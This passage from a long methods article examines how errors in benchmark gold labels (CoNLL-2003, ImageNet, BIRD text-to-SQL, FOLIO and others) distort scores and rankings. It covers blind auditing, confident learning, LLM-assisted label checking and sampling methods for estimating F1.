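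The 6% is harder to confirm because the corrected versions differ from each other. Rueda and colleagues compared their labels with CLEANCONLL word by word and found 622 words labeled differently, more than the 457 they had changed in the original. Many of the differences are choices, such as which entity type to give a national team, so a model's remaining errors depend partly on which version one treats as correct.

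Correcting the labels removed much of the noise, so the remaining errors are better evidence of the models' weaknesses. Rueda and colleagues sorted these errors into missed names, spurious names, wrong boundaries and wrong types. Wrong boundaries were the most common, at 39%. All three models treated "Algerian Moslem" as one name, although the guidelines count it as two. The models did worst on economic news, which is full of obscure companies and acronyms. LUKE scored 92.7 there and 98.3 on sports. Avoiding some mistakes requires information from elsewhere in the story. For example, all three models labeled "Manitoba" a place where it stood for a company called Manitoba Pork.

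### Other corpora, and what researchers use now

Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, corrected OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English corpus with labelled names. To find errors, they read every example of four rare types, searched for words that seldom occur in names of a given type, and checked the most frequent names, rather than relying on a recognition model's predictions. They changed the boundaries or type of about 8% of names, mostly by removing words such as "the" that the guidelines exclude. Models trained and tested on the new labels scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than those trained and tested on the old ones.

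The change in F1 varied widely by entity type. F1 for titles of works rose by more than 10 points with every model, while F1 for amounts of money fell by 2.3 to 3.9. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala suspect that unclear guidelines contributed to such falls. They split "the Supreme Court of the United States" into a court and a country, whereas Rücker and Akbik, who corrected CoNLL-2003, keep "Florida Supreme Court" as one name.

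*A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (Ehsan and Solorio, 2026) corrects corpora in Urdu, Sindhi and Shahmukhi (Western Punjabi), where the main fault is missing names. A model repeatedly labelled the training text and proposed names that the annotators had missed, and the procedure kept only confident proposals that a second model supported. This raised the number of labelled names in the Urdu corpus from 35,631 to 44,677. Models trained on the old and new labels were scored on the same test sets, which one of the researchers had revised by hand. F1 rose from 84.6 to 88.6 for Urdu and by 1.4 points for each of the other two. These gains come entirely from better training data, so they show how label errors affect a model rather than how they distort its score. The procedure can also spread its own early mistakes, as Ehsan and Solorio acknowledge,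 because no person checks the names it adds to the training data.

Researchers now use the corrected CoNLL-2003 labels to measure the quality of other labels. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), language models labelled a part of the corpus that has cleaned labels and scored an F1 between 75.1 and 85.0 against those labels. The original human labels would score about 93 against CLEANCONLL over the whole corpus.

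Researchers also still use the original test labels. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open language models and scored them on the original CoNLL-2003. The best, LLaMA 3.1 8B, had an F1 of 93.85, compared with 93.64 for the best older specialised model in their comparison. On a test set of 5,648 names, that lead amounts to about 12 labels. Zhan and colleagues attribute the models' type errors to a mismatch between the models' knowledge and the annotation guidelines.

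## Does changing the gold labels change which model comes first?

Correcting the labels in CoNLL-2003 changed models' F1 scores by up to three points but mostly left the models in the same order. When the order stays the same, label errors matter little to people who use a benchmark only to choose between models. Studies of photographs, database queries and human ratings have found everything from almost no reordering to a corrected ranking that barely resembles the original, though they usually measured accuracy or an average rating instead of F1.

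### Large test sets with few errors

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, covers ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that a trained model's predictions contradicted. Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of sketches.

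This study compared the accuracy of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and found largely the same ranking after dealing with the label errors. Later papers often cite it as showing that label errors reorder models, but it did not find that for the benchmarks as they stand.

The ranking did change on the mislabelled photographs alone. The large model NASNet came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the systematic errors. But part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the photographs. They used a ResNet-50 model to flag errors, and counted a label as correctable when the workers preferred the class that this model suggested. That favours models similar to ResNet-50, which itself came second on the corrected labels.

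The correctable errors made up only 2.9% of the photographs with a clear label. To simulate noisier test sets, Northcutt and colleagues deleted correctly labelled photographs at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy once mislabelled photographs reached about 9% of the test. At that point, ResNet-50's lead on the other 91% cancels its deficit on the mislabelled ones, so the deficit must be about ten times the lead. At 2.9%, the lead outweighs the deficit, so ResNet-50 still comes first.

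The true share is higher because the algorithm missed some errors. Experts checked a sample of unflagged photographs and found a problem with 16% of them, although most of these showed several objects or fitted neither of the labels offered. By a rough calculation from the experts' figures, errors with one clear correction make up 5% to 6% of the photographs, still below 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of an especially difficult set of ImageNet photographs, also found that corrections changed accuracy more than rankings.

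### Text-to-SQL, where errors are common

Text-to-SQL systems turn plain-language questions into SQL database queries. The gold label is an annotator's query, and execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the gold one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two of the main benchmarks. An AI agent wrote a report on each question, and SQL experts made the final decisions, finding annotation errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten.

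To measure the effect on rankings, they drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set of 1,534, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Execution accuracy rose for 12 systems and fell for four, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. Systems moved by five places on average, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

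To check whether their sample of 100 questions was representative, Jin and colleagues compared the systems' ranking on the uncorrected sample with the ranking on the full development set. The correlation was 0.85, which suggests that the sample reproduces the original leaderboard fairly well. We don't know whether the corrected ranking would hold on the full set, because they corrected only these 100 questions. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems. Its rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, though even the upper end is below 0.85.

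The reordering came partly from changes to the questions and hints. The team corrected 41 gold queries, reworded 19 questions and fixed 17 of the accompanying hints, so the systems were answering somewhat different questions. Correcting only the gold queries produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.59 with the one from the full corrections.

Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, smaller test in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, using BIRD's 106 banking questions, 22 of which had a wrong gold query. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompts against DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, two more elaborate methods that used GPT-3.5. MAC-SQL was narrowly ahead on the original labels. After they corrected the gold queries, MAC-SQL and DIN-SQL tied for last, behind plain GPT-3.5. When they also corrected the questions, GPT-4 came first and DIN-SQL was slightly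 ahead of the other two.

MAC-SQL fell to joint last in Wretblad and colleagues' study but rose from 14th place to fifth in Jin and colleagues' study. The teams used different questions and made different corrections, and Wretblad and colleagues ran each system only once. Both studies are good evidence that the original order is unreliable, but they don't establish which order is right.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

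A ranking can also change without anyone correcting a label, if the organisers recruit different annotators. *STABLEVAL*, by Bonagiri and colleagues, measures this by ranking the systems with all the annotators' ratings, then with only a random subset of annotators, and averaging the correlation between the two rankings over many subsets. A system's score is its average credit per answer, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct.

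Some majority-vote labels depend on a single vote, so leaving out one annotator can change the label and make a system gain or lose credit for the whole answer. The paper states as a general result that one such item is enough to make a ranking unstable, but its proof sketch also requires the systems' scores to be close. If two systems are 30 points apart, a few changed labels will not reverse their order.

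Bonagiri and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates how strict, lenient or erratic each annotator is. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gives the answer its expected credit. Losing one annotator then changes the credit slightly instead of switching it from 1 to 0.

They tested this on MT-Bench, where 65 people judged chatbots' answers and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. As the set of annotators varied, a system's rank had a standard deviation of 0.26 places under majority vote and 0.20 under their method, a modest gain. With all annotators included, both methods ranked the six systems in the same order.

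Their simulations suggest that unreliable annotators distort scores much more than rankings. When the share of adversarial annotators rose from zero to 40%, the typical error in a system's majority-vote score rose from about 4.5 to about 9 points out of 100, but ranking accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.8%. On two real datasets with higher agreement, every method gave the same order each time, but each dataset had only two systems. On the smallest dataset, with 39 medical summaries and two annotators, majority vote was more stable than the new method, which had too few ratings to estimate reliability well.

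### When the order holds and when it breaks

| Test set | Metric | Gold labels changed | Systems | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Accuracy | 2.9% | 34 | Largely unchanged |
| CoNLL-2003 (the CLEANCONLL version) | F1 | 9.4% | 4 | The top two, 0.1 points apart, swapped |
| BIRD, banking questions | Execution accuracy | 21% | 4 | The leader fell to joint last |
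| BIRD, random sample | Execution accuracy | 41%, plus reworded questions | 16 | Correlation of 0.32 with the original order |

The order is less stable when more labels change, but the two BIRD tests are also by far the smallest, so a handful of questions can move a system several places. The most important factor is the number of wrong labels relative to the gap between the systems. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimated that 564 of the 1,534 gold labels in BIRD's full development set, or 37%, are wrong. Correcting one label can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, if one system loses a point and the other gains one. They assumed that every wrong label has this maximum effect, each in a random direction. The standard deviation of the change in the gap is then 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points, so a system needs a lead of about 5.1 points for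 95% confidence that it is ahead. The top systems are 1 to 3 points apart, and the leader's margin over each of the next 20 is smaller than the required lead.

Zhou and colleagues call this a cautious estimate, because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same questions. But it also assumes that corrections are as likely to favour one system as the other, in which case their effects partly cancel. Errors that one system shares with the annotators do not cancel. Two of Jin and colleagues' questions had gold queries that omitted DISTINCT, a keyword that stops a query from counting the same entry twice. CHESS included it and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for the task, omitted it and was marked right. Correcting those two labels widened the gap between the systems by four points on the 100-question sample. If annotators often make the same mistake, a larger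 test set will contain more of those errors, so the advantage to a system that also makes it will not average out.

A second test set from the same annotators may not reveal the problem either. The rankings of the top 30 systems on BIRD's development set and its hidden test set have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, higher than the 0.41 that Zhou and colleagues predicted. They suggest that the two sets may share the same kinds of error. That is possible, but their prediction assumes the worst case for noise, so it would be too low even if the test set were clean.

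F1 rankings can also change when two systems balance precision and recall differently. Correcting the label of an item that both systems answer the same way cannot change the gap between their accuracies, but it can change the gap between their F1 scores, especially if one system flags many more items than the other. Positives missing from the gold labels therefore tend to favour systems that flag fewer items, as in the earlier worked example and with Self-Refine on DocRED. The ImageNet and BIRD studies used accuracy, so they can't show how often this happens.

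*Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) also suggests that corrections affect models unevenly. Crowdworkers relabelled all 106,264 sentences of TACRED, a benchmark for relations between people, organisations and places, and 23.9% of the original labels turned out to be wrong. F1 rose by 14.3 points on average, but the gain varied by model, so no single adjustment converts old scores into new ones. The team also merged and redefined some relations, so part of the rise may come from the new conventions.

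### Testing the difference under each set of labels

Even with perfect labels, a small lead can be due to which items happen to be in the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the results on several public leaderboards and found that on one of them, Tau2 Airline, the data could not separate the leading five of the seven models. A researcher comparing two models therefore has to ask whether the lead would hold with different items as well as with better labels.

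A test of which model comes first should measure the difference between the models' scores. Suppose two models each answer yes or no to 1,000 items and are right about 80% of the time. They give the same answer on 940 items, which don't affect the difference. On the other 60, the gold labels match model A 40 times and model B 20 times, so A leads by 2 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 3.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but 1.5 points with a paired test, which uses only the 60 items where the models differ.

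Now suppose experts recheck the labels and find that 15 of the disputed ones are wrong. Of those 15, 12 had matched A's predictions and 3 had matched B's.

| | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items only A gets right | 40 | 31 | −9 |
| Items only B gets right | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| A's lead in points (95% interval) | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.7) | −1.8 (−3.3 to −0.3) |

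A's lead is statistically significant on the original labels but disappears on the corrected ones, although only 1.5% of the test set's labels changed. The significance test was done correctly, but it only shows that A would probably lead again on new items labelled in the same way. The last column shows whether the labels affect the comparison, and here they clearly do.

For F1, the intervals can come from a paired bootstrap, which scores both models on the same items in each resample. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used this method for their two annotators.

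Zhou and colleagues compared their error detector with alternatives on 200 BIRD questions, using a paired bootstrap with a single set of labels. The detector's F1 was 0.071 higher than that of a majority vote among four language models (interval 0.035 to 0.114), but only 0.031 higher than that of a rule trained to combine the four models' verdicts (0.000 to 0.065). The 0.031 lead is small enough that a few disputed labels could remove it, and the 200 labels are the team's own judgments about which gold queries are wrong.

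Researchers who lack a second set of labels and only need to compare two models by accuracy can relabel just the items on which the models disagree, preferably without knowing which model gave which answer. In the example, that means checking 60 items instead of 1,000. This is not enough for F1, because label errors on items where the models agree also affect the gap between their F1 scores.

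## How does error analysis tell a model's mistake from a mistake in the gold?

Error analysis means reading the items on which a model and the gold labels differ and deciding which of the two is wrong. Researchers usually do it to find their models' weaknesses. It can also show how much of the gap between a measured F1 and a perfect score comes from the gold labels, provided the judges don't know which label came from the model and the sample is drawn properly.

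### A blind audit, step by step

Some disagreements arise because the software recorded the model's answer incorrectly, so auditors should check for this first. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. The software for one of them, RedSage-Bench, cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before giving an answer, so the software recorded an empty answer and marked it wrong. Letting the model finish and removing the reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

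The auditors then draw separate random samples of the false positives and false negatives, perhaps 100 of each. The samples are separate because positives missing from the gold labels turn up among the false positives, while items wrongly labeled positive turn up among the false negatives. The samples must be random because a selection of the most striking cases would not give a reliable estimate of the percentage of errors that come from the gold labels.

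The judges should not know which label came from the model. They can see both labels in random order, or neither. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) chose the second option in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, where two of them judged shuffled texts with no labels attached. Judging without labels takes longer, but it also lets a judge arrive at an answer that neither the model nor the gold gave. Preferably, judges should also have no stake in the outcome. Some of the judges who blamed the gold label for 47% of a model's apparent errors on CoNLL-2003 did have one.

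Two people judge each item independently and choose one of four verdicts: the model is wrong, the gold label is wrong, both answers are defensible, or the item is undecidable. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) used a similar scheme for 50 apparent false alarms, in which a language model had objected to a step in a worked solution that the benchmark marked as correct. Only one person judged them, so the reproducibility of the verdicts is unknown. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two judges agreed on 75.7% of the items before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards. Most of the labels that changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one judge had found a contradiction that the other had overlooked.

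Ambiguity alone should not count as a gold error. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) recorded ambiguity and error separately when it relabelled two benchmarks that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. Two reviewers with training in logic each read half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and settled these cases by discussion. They judged the formula wrong in 117 of FOLIO's 275 validation entries (42.5%) and in 42 of 100 MALLS entries. They also marked 17.8% of FOLIO entries and 51% of MALLS entries as ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible. Nineteen of the 51 ambiguous MALLS entries also had a wrong formula. In the other 32, a model's formula can differ from a correct gold formula and still be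 right.

Sorting the gold errors by type helps auditors find the rest. In FOLIO, 10.5% of entries had syntax errors such as unmatched brackets, which a program can find. Another 32% had well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, which a person has to find by reading. Several errors of the same type may also point to a convention. FOLIO's formulas treat "school events" as the name of a single thing instead of a class of things, which is unusual, but Brunello and colleagues did not count it as an error because the formulas do so consistently. If a benchmark follows a convention only some of the time, as CoNLL-2003 did with national teams and hospitals, auditors should search the whole benchmark for the pattern, including items on which the model and the gold agree, since the model may have learned the faulty version.

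### How software finds suspect labels

Brunello and colleagues read every entry, which is too much work for most benchmarks. Software can instead choose which labels people should check. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used method of the same name, which needs only the gold labels and a classifier's probabilities.

1. Split the data into parts and, for each part, train a classifier on the other parts. Every item then gets its probabilities from a classifier that has not seen its label.
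2. For each class, take the items with that gold label and average the probability that the classifier gave to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, keep the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Treat the item as a suspect if the class found in this way differs from its gold label.

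Suppose a benchmark has 50 posts labelled "abusive" and 950 labelled "not abusive". A classifier gives the first group an average probability of 0.70 for "abusive" and the second an average of 0.95 for "not abusive".

| Post | Gold label | Probability of "abusive" | Probability of "not abusive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not abusive | 0.80 | 0.20 | Suspect, because 0.80 is above 0.70 |
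| B | not abusive | 0.60 | 0.40 | Left out, because neither reaches its threshold |
| C | abusive | 0.10 | 0.90 | Left out, because neither reaches its threshold |
| D | abusive | 0.03 | 0.97 | Suspect, because 0.97 is above 0.95 |

The classifier's prediction differs from the gold label for all four posts, but the method picks only two. It doesn't pick Post C because this classifier routinely gives "not abusive" a very high probability, so 0.90 is weaker evidence against the gold label than it seems.

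The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose the method assigns a class to 36 of the 50 gold-abusive posts and puts 6 of those 36 under "not abusive". It assumes the 14 posts it left out would split the same way, which gives 50 × 6/36, or about 8 wrong labels. If it assigns a class to 608 of the other 950 posts and puts 8 of those under "abusive", it estimates 950 × 8/608, or about 13 more. The researchers can then rank all the posts by how far the model's probability for the gold label falls below its probability for the best alternative, and have people check the worst 21.

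Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels, and no correct ones, if errors depend only on an item's true class and the classifier's probabilities are not too far off. Annotators' consistent mistakes, such as always labelling coded insults "not abusive", break the first condition. The classifier learns these mistakes too, so the method does not flag them.

Other detectors rely on different signs of error. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for comparing detectors, includes one that uses the classifier's behavior during training and one that compares each label with the labels of the most similar items. The second works without a trained classifier and suits inconsistent labels, but it assumes that similar items should have the same label.

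Researchers can also look for labels that differ from several models' predictions. Reiss and colleagues did this on CoNLL-2003 with deliberately weak classifiers. With language models, this requires no training. Nahum and colleagues asked GPT-4 and PaLM 2, in four wordings, whether the second text in a pair was factually consistent with the first. They averaged the probabilities of the answers and treated a label as suspect if the average favoured the opposite label.

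Brunello and colleagues had language models judge each logic formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and rewrite any they did not accept. The model Gemma rejected only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas. With the models' help, 90% of the formulas were correct after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the entries. In random order, people would have had to review over 76%. Much of that gain must come from the models' rewrites, because FOLIO started with 57.5% of its formulas correct and reviewing a fifth of the entries could add at most 20 points.

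A model that audits gold labels can object to correct ones if its instructions are wrong. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, had all 1,533 entries checked by a model that took no part in building it. The first instructions described some of the gold labels incorrectly, and correcting the instructions removed more than 600 of the model's major objections.

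### How often the suspects are real errors

| What flagged the label | Items | Who checked | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Ten image, text and audio test sets | Five crowdworkers per item | 51% on average |
| GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together | Four sets of text pairs | Two experts | 28% to 62%, depending on the set |
| A majority of models | Cybersecurity questions | An AI verifier that searched for evidence | 23.8% |
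| A model outside the project | *RealCompanion* entries | Human readers | Half to three quarters, depending on the group |

The 51% from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* is an average over very different results. Crowdworkers confirmed 15% of the flags in a set of handwritten digits and 90% of those in a set of sound recordings. Many of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled, such as a view from inside a cockpit labelled as an aeroplane. The figure also depends on what counts as an error. The workers rejected the gold label for 54% of the flagged ImageNet photographs, but a majority preferred the method's suggested class for only 26%. In the rest of the rejected cases, they saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree.

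The share for Nahum and colleagues is a rough calculation from their published percentages. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the gold labels, and between 6.2% and 21.2% of all labels were wrong. Where the models gave the opposite label more than 95% confidence, over two thirds of the gold labels were wrong.

In the cybersecurity audit, most of the models disagreed with the gold label on 1,140 questions, and the verifier checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors, cleared 653 labels and left 107 unresolved. Berriche and colleagues stress that 23.8% is the share of flagged labels that were wrong, not an error rate for the benchmarks. The 238 confirmed errors amount to 0.5% of all 48,662 questions. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody checked the questions on which most models agreed with the gold label.

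The FOLIO and MALLS percentages can be read as error rates, because the reviewers read every entry. Correcting the entries raised the accuracy of three language models by 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and 16 to 20 on MALLS. Accuracy here is the share of formulas logically equivalent to the gold formula. Part of the gain may come from the corrected lists of required symbols that the models also received.

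A detector can be right about most of the labels it flags and still miss many errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo of Meta tested two 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as auditors of ImageNet photographs that people had already relabelled. On photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the models were right 86% of the time when both called a label wrong, and they caught 68% of the errors. On random photographs, they were right 68% of the time and caught 47% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, they caught only one of the roughly 14 errors that a human annotator found in a sample of 140. An auditor's results on one kind of material are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

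### Test sets made of items that models fail

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. Such benchmarks tend to collect label errors, because a correct answer counts as a mistake when the gold label is wrong.

Guo measured the size of this effect with 66 image classifiers and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A human relabelling of the whole set found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 photographs, and 61% of these had a wrong label. By a rough calculation, every classifier failed on about a fifth of all mislabelled photographs but on fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Adding more classifiers, or giving each one more attempts, removes correctly labelled photographs from this set faster than mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises as the test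 gets "harder". Only 11% of the 1,892 photographs were the kind a benchmark builder would want, correctly labelled and with one labelled object that no model could name.

ImageNet-Hard was made this way, from photographs that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,464 of these to photographs with a clear verdict in the human relabelling, and found that the benchmark accepts no correct label for 32% of them. The benchmark's creators had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining images were still mislabelled.

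This concentration of label errors can be avoided. ImageNet-A also started from photographs that classifiers got wrong, but people then selected clear images of a single object. In a blind check, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The classifiers used to choose its photographs also had only 200 classes to pick from. When Guo repeated that selection on ImageNet's own photographs, the limit on classes made the test set smaller, but label errors were less concentrated in it than its size would suggest.

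### Errors that never appear as disagreements

Checking only the items on which the model and the gold differ misses the errors they share. With two classes, every gold error found this way is a case where the model was right, so correcting it can only raise the model's F1. Correcting the shared errors would lower it.

Suppose a model has 800 true positives, 200 false positives, 200 false negatives and 8,800 true negatives on a benchmark of 10,000 items. Its measured F1 is 0.80. Experts check 100 random items from each group. For simplicity, assume they can determine the correct label for every item they check.

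| Group | Items | Truly positive among 100 checked | Estimated truly positive in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and gold both positive | 800 | 98 | 784 |
| Only the model positive | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Only the gold positive | 200 | 70 | 140 |
| Model and gold both negative | 8,800 | 1 | 88 |

If the experts had checked only the second and third groups, they would have credited the model with 800 + 80 = 880 correct flags out of 1,000 and counted 880 + 140 = 1,020 actual positives in the benchmark. F1 would have been 2 × 880 / (1,000 + 1,020), or 0.871.

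Checking all four groups gives 784 + 80 = 864 correct flags and 864 + 140 + 88 = 1,092 actual positives. F1 is then 2 × 864 / (1,000 + 1,092), or 0.826. The original labels did understate the model's quality, but correcting them raises F1 by 0.026 rather than 0.071. Most of the difference between those two gains comes from the 88 positives that both the model and the annotators missed.

In Nahum and colleagues' study, experts rechecked only the labels that differed from the language models' answers. After the corrections, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for GPT-4 and from 0.71 to 0.81 for PaLM 2. Because these two models' answers determined which labels were rechecked, every correction moved the gold towards their joint answer. The experts worked blind and their corrections may all be right, but the rise is an upper estimate of what the two models would have gained from a full recheck. Two smaller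 models trained on the original labels didn't gain. One stayed at 0.87 and the other fell from 0.76 to 0.73, which Nahum and colleagues attribute to patterns learned from the faulty training labels.

The ImageNet-Hard audit shows how large the flaw can be. Guo first added the classes from the human relabelling to the accepted answers but kept the original labels, so models could gain points but not lose any. The best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only the classes that people had found in the photograph, so models no longer got credit for repeating a wrong label. On the 87% of photographs that show any ImageNet class, the same model rose by only 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, which is within chance. It gained points on 26% of the photographs it had originally got wrong but lost them on 13% of those it had originally got right.

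Automatic detectors have a similar weakness. Tittelfitz's proof concerns cleaning test labels with the model under test. Although it doesn't strictly cover confident learning software, Tittelfitz adds that this software has the same weakness, since its mistakes also tend to fall on the items that the tested model gets wrong. Using a detector unrelated to the tested model helps, but errors that the detector, the model and the annotators all make will still go undetected.

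### Estimating F1 from a small checked sample

The figure of 0.826 is uncertain, mainly because the experts found one positive among 100 apparent true negatives, and each of those 100 represents 88 items. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from 2 to 480 hidden positives among the 8,800 items. F1 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.86. The other three groups are small, and sampling error in them adds only about 0.02 either way.

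Checking more of the true negatives would narrow the interval. If we checked 1,000 and found 10 errors, it would run from about 0.80 to 0.84. Because errors are so rare among these items, statisticians have looked for samples that give more information per item.

An estimate from a sample that over-represents some items must correct for this. Sawade and colleagues worked out the correction for F-scores, and *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) gives their formula. For F1, a checked item counts 1 if the model flagged it and it is truly positive, ½ if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The formula multiplies each count by the number of items that the checked item represents, then divides the total for correctly flagged items by the total for all checked items. In the example, the correct flags add up to 98 × 8 + 40 × 2 = 864. The model's mistakes add up to ½ × (2 × 8 + 60 × 2 + 70 × 2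 + 1 × 88) = 182, so the estimate is again 864 / (864 + 182) = 0.826.

The experts can then concentrate on the items most likely to be hidden positives. Suppose an independent model ranks the 8,800 apparent true negatives by how likely they are to be positive, and the top 800 contain 80 of the 88 hidden positives. Checking 300 of the 8,800 at random would estimate the number of hidden positives with a standard error of about 50. Checking 150 random items from the top 800 and 150 from the other 8,000 would cut the standard error to about 27, roughly the same as checking 900 of the 8,800 at random.

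Checking 150 of the 8,000 unsuspicious items can't guarantee that the rest are clean. The experts would probably find no positives among the 150, but that result is compatible with up to 2.4% of the group, or 194 items, being positive. A good detector makes the estimate more accurate on average, but it doesn't provide that guarantee.

The estimate can also use the model's predictions directly. Suppose the independent model's probabilities imply 120 positives among the 8,800 items. Experts check 300 of these at random and find 3 positives, where the model's probabilities imply 4.1. Each checked item represents 29.3 of the 8,800, so the correction is (3 − 4.1) × 29.3, or −32, and the estimate is 88. This correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A better model mainly reduces the random variation in the estimate.

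Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine these ideas in a method called ATLAS. It divides the items into groups, predicts what experts would say about each, and updates the predictions after every check. It assigns most of the experts' checks to large groups whose effect on the score is uncertain. The experts can stop whenever the confidence interval is narrow enough, because ATLAS uses intervals that remain valid at every stopping point. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so if people keep checking until the result looks precise, the interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

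Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on 33,403 labels of wildlife recorded in Kenya. ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, while an older method with the same guarantee needed 4,021. They also tested it on CoNLL-2003, treating the CLEANCONLL corrections as the truth. One rival method typically needed fewer checks on that dataset, but it reached the required precision in only three quarters of the runs, while ATLAS reached it in all of them.

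These tests measured the share of wrong labels, and the same method extends to F1. That share is not enough, because some wrong labels affect the result more than others. Landowners' conservation payments depend on a measure of species diversity, which in the Kenyan data was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts checked them. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common antelopes changes the measure little. Similarly, a wrong label changes F1 much more if the item is truly positive or the model flagged it.

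The best way to draw the sample depends on how well the model's scores predict its errors. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), on programs that match records of the same person or product, warns that a sampling plan fixed from the scores can be far from optimal if the scores are unreliable. Its method instead revises the plan as checked labels come in. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) found that Poisson sampling, which selects each item independently with its own probability, estimates F1 more accurately than the weighted sampling of Sawade and colleagues. A team can test a plan before paying experts by simulating it on benchmarks with complete answer keys. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) did this for accuracy rather than F1, revealing only the answers each plan would have sampled and repeating the process 5,000 times to measure how far the estimates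 fell from the true value.

All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. When Guo gave the annotator in the ImageNet-Hard audit some images with known labels, the annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones. Allowing for such misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57% among the benchmark's images from other sources, with an interval from 40% to 90%. The opposite mistake, calling a correct label wrong, matters more among the true negatives. If experts wrongly call 1% of ordinary negatives positive, they will find about one "hidden positive" in every 100 they check, even in a perfectly labelled benchmark. The worked example has the same rate, so a second expert should confirm every hidden positive before it counts.

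## What if more than one answer is right?

Auditors often find that a model's answer and the gold label are both defensible. Standard F1 still counts the model's answer as a mistake, because it allows only one correct label per item. Researchers have tried several ways to accept more answers while still marking each one right or wrong. Each method fixes some faults in the gold labels and leaves others, and most also raise scores.

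### Several references and the best match

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask questions about a passage and usually score an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. *SQuAD* (2016) does this with token-level F1. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. Punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" don't count.

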